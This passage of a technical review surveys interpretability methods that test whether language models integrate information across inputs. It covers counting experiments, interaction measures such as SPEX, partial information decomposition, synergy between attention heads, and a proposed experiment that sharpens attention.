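After 40 steps, $z_{40}$ depends on every letter, although no step had to attend to more than one of them. Only an average of the maps over the whole count would look broad. Because integration happens across steps, no single map, including the final one, shows how much information the answer depends on.

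The amount of reasoning fits this account. It grew markedly with the number of letters in every model and fell only slightly when the difference between the targets was larger. Still, Xue and colleagues chose these trials as illustrations. They report that most of the others they inspected looked similar, but give no count. They also did not alter the written totals to see whether the answers changed.

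In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran interventions of this kind on a related task. They scattered records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" through long essays and asked models to count them. Their detailed tests used passages of about 10,000 tokens and two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Xue and colleagues also studied a version of Gemma-4-E4B.

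When the models listed the records before answering, certain heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. In one Qwen example with ten records, about 90% of a head's attention to the records went to the next one. Removing such heads raised the rate at which the model failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Removing random heads from the same layers raised it by only 10 and 7 points.

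Shan and colleagues then kept the written list fixed and blanked out the model's internal vectors for either the original records or the list:

| Blanked out before the final answer | Qwen3-8B correct | Gemma-4-E4B correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97% | 70% |
| Original records | 97% | 70% |
| Written list | 1% | 15% |

The last step no longer required the records. As with the chain-of-thought prompts, a saliency map of the finished text would not show the records' indirect influence through the list.

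The researchers also tested whether the models track their progress internally. In lists without numbers, they copied the internal state from one item to the item before it. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. When each item was given its own state back, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. The copied state also contained the content of the record, so the models may have been tracking their place in the passage instead of a number.

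#### Broad attention in direct counting

Unlike Xue and colleagues, Shan and colleagues found broad attention when the models answered directly. In the heads they selected, the effective number of records attended to was about 80% of the total. Removing these heads changed Qwen's count by an average of 55% of the true number, compared with 4% for removing random heads. In Gemma, the figures were 25% and 6%. Broad attention contributed to an attempt at integration, but the models counted poorly. Neither model was right on any of ten test passages with ten records. Across 12 pairs of thinking and non-thinking models, thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

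The choice of heads may explain some of the disagreement. Shan and colleagues ranked heads by a score that rewards both breadth and total attention to the records, so removing the highest-scoring heads does not show that breadth itself mattered. Xue and colleagues selected heads by their total attention to the letters in thinking trials, whether that attention was broad or narrow. The tasks also differ, since one presents a continuous passage and the other presents one letter per turn.

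Both experiments involve counting, and the letter task ends with a simple comparison of two totals. A model can count by updating a running total one item at a time. In a conjunction, a later fact may determine which earlier fact matters, so the same narrow steps may not be enough.

### Whether the count already existed

Xue and colleagues favour the view that the model constructs a count while thinking, and that it has no such count when it answers directly. Alternatively, the model may have already formed a count while receiving the letters, and thinking only helped it use that count. Concentrated attention fits either view, since the last turn could contain a running total of everything before it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for such a total in the models' internal vectors.

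Other experiments make the alternative plausible. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items. In six open-weight models, they trained a linear readout, a regression that predicts the count from an internal vector. In early layers, its rounded prediction was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time, but accuracy was lower by the last layer. On sequences too long for the models to count reliably, the early-layer prediction still rose with the true count, while the last-layer prediction fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes counting errors to a routing failure, not a missing count.

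A model does not necessarily use a readable count. When Dai and Fan shifted the readable value at the final token, the answer almost never changed. Shifting it at all the item positions in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models. In those models, the count was therefore spread over many positions, and the models used it before the final layers.

Dai and Fan also found a limit to written counting. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the longest sequence of identical items a model could usually count was zero. They suggest that a written total helps only if the model can tell which item it belongs to. In the letter task every turn had a step number, and in the record task every record named a different city. Identical items have no such labels, so a model that looks back for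 the next one cannot easily tell where it stopped.

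## Tests for whether pieces of information are used together

An integration kernel shows how much an answer depends on each item, but a model can produce that dependence by adding up separate effects. To find out whether a model uses two facts together, a researcher has to measure how much each fact affects the answer with and without the other.

### Removing facts separately and together

The smallest such test takes four runs of the model: one with both facts, one with only X, one with only Y and one with neither. If $f$ is the logit of the answer, the interaction is

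$$f(X, Y) - f(X) - f(Y) + f(\varnothing)$$

Suppose X alone raises the logit by 0.2 and Y alone by 0.3, but together they raise it by 3.0. The interaction is 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 2.5, so most of the effect requires both facts. If they instead add 1.4 and 1.6 separately and 3.0 together, the interaction is zero. If either fact is enough on its own, each might add 3.0 alone and the two together still only 3.0, so the interaction is −3.0.

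| Relation between the facts | X alone | Y alone | Both | Interaction | Removal scores (X, Y) | Shapley values (X, Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunction | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7, 2.8 | 1.45, 1.55 |
| Accumulation | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 1.6 |
| Redundancy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The three saliency maps are almost the same when computed with Shapley values, with an effective number of about two facts in each. Shapley values average a fact's effect over both orders of adding the facts. Removal scores identify the redundant facts, but they are spread equally evenly across the facts for conjunction and accumulation.

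The result depends on the scale used to measure the output. In the example of the accumulating facts, suppose the question has two possible answers and the right one starts 3 logits behind. Its probability is 0.05 with neither fact, 0.17 with X alone, 0.20 with Y alone and 0.50 with both. The interaction is 0.18 in probability but zero in logits. A researcher testing whether effects add up should therefore use logits, or at least report the scale.

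The result also depends on what replaces a missing fact. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses values drawn from a reference set, and treats the choice of that set as part of the definition of what is being measured. It uses the same draws in all four runs, which cancels much of the random variation if neighbouring runs vary together closely enough.

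### Comparisons and three-way combinations

The four runs cannot detect a comparison that the model computes as a difference, because $a - b$ is additive. Testing for a comparison requires changing the values instead of removing them.

Suppose a prompt says that river A is 900 km long and river B is 700 km long, and asks which is longer. The test measures the model's preference for A, which is A's logit minus B's. Raising B's length to 800 km should lower that preference, and raising it to 1,000 km should reverse it. Adding 100 km to both lengths should leave the preference roughly unchanged. A model that relied on B's length alone would pass the first check but fail the last.

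A model could pass both checks by scoring rivers A and B separately and choosing the one with the higher logit at the final step. Increasing B's length would then raise B's logit without changing A's. If A's logit also falls relative to an unrelated word's, B's length has affected A's score before the final step.

The other gap concerns combinations of three facts. Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way exclusive-or of yes-or-no facts, where the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are true. Someone who knows only two of the facts can only guess the answer, so no pair shows any interaction when the third is missing. They prove that standard pairwise scores in this case either are zero or spread the three-way effect over the pairs, giving misleading values of plus or minus 1/4.

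The four-run test does work if the third fact stays in the prompt, because the answer then depends on the exclusive-or of the other two. That is a good reason to leave the rest of a prompt intact when testing a pair. Aghilar and colleagues measure what each input adds when combined with every possible set of the others. In a test on ten GPT-2 attention heads that help to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, this method separated backup heads, which duplicate the work of others, from pairs of heads that matter mainly in combination. But ten heads already have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing every combination of words would be impractical for a prompt with hundreds of them.

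### Measuring interactions in long inputs

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. Its method handles about 1,000 by masking many words at once in carefully chosen patterns.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum over groups of words:

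$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

$m$ records which words the researcher has kept, and $k$ is a group of words. The sign is positive if an even number of the group's words are kept and negative if an odd number are. The coefficient $F(k)$ is the strength of the group's joint effect. For a pair, $F(k)$ is a quarter of the interaction from the four-run test, averaged over every way of keeping or masking the other words. For the conjunction in the table above, it would be 0.625.

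The method relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few of these coefficients are large. The large ones also tend to involve small groups, usually of fewer than five words. SPEX finds them in three steps:

- It chooses masking patterns that sort the coefficients into bins and add up the contents of each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one that matters.
- It repeats the runs after switching a fixed set of words from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so each switch gives a clue about which words are in the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a standard tool of digital communication, which means that a few misleading clues do no harm.
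- Once it has identified a coefficient, it takes that coefficient's effect out of the other bins, which may isolate another one.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. They randomly masked each text in 10,000 new ways and checked how well SPEX's description of the model predicted the output. SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score words one at a time. On HotpotQA, where answering a question requires information from up to three sentences, the top interactions SPEX found matched the sentences people had marked as necessary more often than the interactions found by two rival methods. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

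For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. SPEX attributes the effect to the two words together, which is consistent with the verdict turning negative when only "never" is masked.

An interaction isn't always a sign of good reasoning. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a four-way interaction between the two mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the error. The model used these words together, but probably because they matched the familiar puzzle.

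#### Cost and cheaper alternatives

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that the method needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs. The number of runs rises only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so going from 100 to 1,000 inputs requires about 50% more runs, while the number of pairs grows a hundredfold. Still, 20,000 runs to explain one answer is too many for most purposes.

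Butler and colleagues cut the number of maskings about tenfold by using another regularity. In the two tasks they examined, when a group of words had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one of its words also had large coefficients. Decision trees learn such nested effects well, so they fit trees to a smaller sample of maskings and extracted the interactions from them. The method does badly on functions without this nesting, such as a three-way exclusive-or, where none of the smaller groups has any effect, and they confirm this weakness in simulations.

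The newest method, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), also starts from trees. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and works with thousands of inputs. It can correct for errors in the trees, but with many inputs or with groups of three or more, the correction often adds more noise than it removes.

SPEX's reliance on sparsity is a more serious restriction when the question is how broadly a model integrates information. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. Suppose a model counts dozens of votes and its output flips at the halfway mark. Whether any one vote matters then depends on nearly all the others, so the output involves weak interactions among a huge number of groups. SPEX is therefore far better suited to answers that depend on two or three sentences than to answers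 that draw on the whole text, for which a broad attention or saliency map would be most justified.

### Synergy

The interaction describes how the model responds to one prompt. Information theory offers a different definition of joint use, based on how much information the sources give about a target over many cases. For example, if the target is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, seeing one flip gives no information about it, while seeing both gives one bit, which determines it. Information that is available only from the sources together is called synergy.

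Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The information from $X_1$ alone is $\text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$, the information from $X_2$ alone is $\text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$, and the information from both together is $\text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$. These three equations have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts.

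The next table applies that rule to two fair coins, each worth 0 or 1. Its second column gives the interaction from the four-run test, where 0 stands for a missing fact and 1 for a present one.

| Target | Interaction | Bits from one coin | Bits from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive-or | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both coins are 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
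| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Synergy differs from interaction. The sum has no interaction, yet it has as much synergy as the exclusive-or, because one term is not enough to determine the sum. Measuring synergy therefore detects the comparison that the four-run test misses, but it cannot distinguish that comparison from accumulation.

The table also shows half a bit of redundancy for coins that are independent of each other. Some researchers reject the rule for reasons like this. In their October 2026 position paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas describe several alternative definitions and note that some of the principles behind them are incompatible. They consider no definition universally best, but they argue that AI researchers should stop using "synergy" and "emergence" informally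 and tie both words to a measurement of this kind.

#### Synergy between pieces of text

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) apply the decomposition to written reasoning in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, also from October. They count two steps as synergistic if one works out $3x$, the next works out $2y$ and the answer is $3x + 2y$. This agrees with the table, since the steps only need to be added.

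The main aim is to detect repetitive steps, meaning those whose information about the answer is mostly redundant with earlier steps. On reasoning in which annotators had marked redundant steps, this measure was over 10 percentage points more accurate than two simpler ones. But it measures the information the steps carry about the answer and doesn't show whether the model used that information. Two steps can be measured as synergistic even if the model wrote the answer from memory.

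Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, come closer to testing whether a model uses pieces of information together. They took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises, and measured how well a language model predicted each claim given both premises, either premise alone, or neither. These are the same four runs as in the interaction test, with log-probability as the output. Under the minimum rule, redundancy is the smaller of the two single-premise gains, and synergy is the gain from both premises minus the larger single-premise gain. Synergy minus redundancy therefore equals the interaction.

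If the figures in the earlier examples are read as gains in log-probability, two facts that add 0.2 and 0.3 alone and 3.0 together have a synergy of 2.7 and a redundancy of 0.2. Two facts that add 1.4 and 1.6 alone and 3.0 together have a synergy of 1.4 and a redundancy of 1.4, even though their joint gain is just the sum of their separate gains. Positive synergy therefore does not prove that facts add more together than the sum of what they add alone.

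In the essays, synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token, which Goodall and colleagues present as evidence that premises provide more information about a claim together than separately. But in the same runs, redundancy averaged 0.63, and the interaction was negative, at −0.34 for two premises. The equivalent index for larger groups was −0.87 for three premises and −1.41 for four. On the stricter interaction measure, the typical pair of premises was more redundant than synergistic, but 32% of pairs had a positive interaction.

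### Synergy between attention heads

The best-known results on synergy in language models concern attention heads instead of text. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models write 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to abstract reasoning. At every token they recorded one number per head, the length of its output vector. For each pair of heads, they measured how well the current two lengths predicted the next two. Their synergy score is the part of this predictive information that is available only from the two heads together, both at the current token and at the next. They averaged each head's synergy scores over all its partners and did the same for redundancy.

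Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, while redundancy dominated the early and late layers. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern when its expert subnetworks were analyzed instead of its attention heads. In a model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged later.

Removing heads from most to least synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to a random quarter, and adding it to the redundant heads reduced accuracy least. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half of a small model's heads by reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the best results, but with supervised training the choice of heads made no difference.

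Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the same arrangement using nearly the same scores, which they calculated from a model's answers to ten school maths problems. They call the two types of head "composition" and "preservation" heads. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing composition heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing preservation heads had the least effect.

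They also looked for abstract rules in the layers. They built sequences with the same pattern from two non-overlapping sets of words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained a classifier to recognise the pattern in sequences from one set. The classifier transferred best to the other set when it used what the middle layers had added. The words in the sequence were also harder to recover in those layers.

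#### What these scores leave out

Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, but neither removal experiment describes drawing its random heads for comparison from the same layers, although *Thought Anchors* did. Middle layers may simply be more important for maths. Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest this, since disturbing whole middle layers had the largest effect on later layers.

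A deeper problem is that the scores contain no information about the prompt. The length of a head's output shows how strongly the head is writing, but not what it is writing. A head might write "river A is longer" at one token and "river B is longer" at another, in vectors of equal length, and the score would not distinguish them. The scores also measure how well the heads' activity predicts their own future activity, not the answer. Two heads' activity can jointly predict how active they will be at the next token without either head having combined two facts from the question. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length alone is a simplification, and Riedl and Rosas add that the results cover only pairs of heads.

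The location of the interactions depends on the measure used. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using accuracy on history questions as the output. They compared layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, and found that interactions became markedly more important with depth, especially those between heads in the same layer. Their measure of importance squares each coefficient, so it counts heads that duplicate one another as much as heads that depend on one another. The result may therefore be consistent with the finding that late layers are redundant.

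In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) reports redundancy among groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT. He reduced each head to the list of tokens that received its largest weight and calculated how much information heads share over 500 maths problems. For BERT, the value was about 6.215 for almost every pair. This is the natural logarithm of 500, which any two heads would share if each head's list were different for every problem. The uniform result may reflect the number of problems rather than a shared function. The evidence for redundant early layers comes mainly from the two studies of output length.

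*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) ties the scores to the input by masking the image and the text separately, in models that take both, and measuring how each head's information changes. This amounts to a four-run test for every head, but the classification relies mostly on the separate effects. A head counts as a "synergy head" if it carries a fair amount of information and is not specific to image or text, so such a head may use both without combining them.

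### An experiment that changes breadth

None of these methods measures how broad a model's attention is. To test whether broad attention helps a model integrate information, researchers would have to vary that breadth and check whether performance drops more on questions that need several facts than on questions that need one.

An experiment could ask one-fact and two-fact questions about the same passage, which keeps the length of the text fixed. For example, a passage about two rivers can support both "How long is river A?" and "Which river is longer?" To keep difficulty from confounding the comparison, the researchers would replace some neutral sentences with equally long confusing ones until the model was as accurate on the one-fact questions as on the two-fact questions. Confusing sentences may themselves broaden attention, so some questions should be hard for another reason, such as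 unusual wording.

The next step is to measure breadth separately for each head, as Ostmeier and colleagues do, rather than averaging across a layer. Li and colleagues describe a variant of attention entropy that could help. It uses only the first 256 positions and rescales their weights, so every measurement covers the same number of tokens. If some heads are still broader on two-fact questions after this matching, they are the ones to manipulate.

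A simple way to do so is to multiply a head's attention scores by a constant $\beta$ before the softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta s_m}}$$

Values above 1 sharpen the head's attention and values below 1 flatten it. Suppose a head scores one needed fact at 5, another at 4 and 98 other tokens at 0, with each fact a single token:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the first fact | Weight on the second fact | Weight on everything else | Effective number of tokens |
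| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 1.5 |

Sharpening is more informative than flattening. It should help with a question that needs only the first fact, but if the model relies on this head for both facts, it should hurt performance on a question that needs both. If the extra breadth was only noise, sharpening should help with both kinds of question or make no difference. Flattening makes both facts harder to pick out, so it would probably do harm in either case.

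Accuracy could fall more on two-fact questions even if the change impairs only retrieval, because these questions give the model two chances to fail. Suppose the change lowers the probability of retrieving any one fact from 0.9 to 0.8. Accuracy then falls by 10 percentage points on one-fact questions, but by 17 points on two-fact questions, from 81% to 64%. To separate retrieving from combining, a third kind of question could ask the model to state both lengths without comparing them. If sharpening lowers accuracy more on the comparison than on the list, the head contributes to more than retrieval. The researchers should also apply the same change to other heads in the same layers.

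*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) moved the documents that a question depends on to different places in a long prompt. Success was limited by whichever fact the model was least able to recognise, and the distance between the facts hardly mattered. Models may therefore fail many multi-fact questions because they can't find one of the facts.

Researchers have carried out other parts of the design. In *Think Parallax* (2025), removing a selected group of heads barely changed the score on questions that needed one step but lowered it by 0.262 on questions that needed three or more. Those heads belong to a system that searches a database of linked facts, not to a language model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that removing certain heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its scores on HotpotQA. Both studies remove heads entirely, which eliminates everything the heads contribute, not just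 the breadth of their attention. Veličković and colleagues sharpened attention, which slightly improved their small network's ability to find a maximum, but they did not vary how many facts a question needed.

*Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) compares removing attention heads in bursts with removing them independently. "Concentrated" and "diffuse" in its title refer to these two ways of removing heads, not to how widely the heads attend.

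No published study appears to sharpen or flatten attention heads on matched one-fact and multi-fact questions, or to compare attention entropy with synergy. The second comparison would take little compute, since a single run of a model produces both the attention weights and the output lengths needed to calculate synergy scores. If the synergistic heads in the middle layers attended no more broadly than their neighbours, breadth of attention would be a poor guide even to this loose kind of integration.
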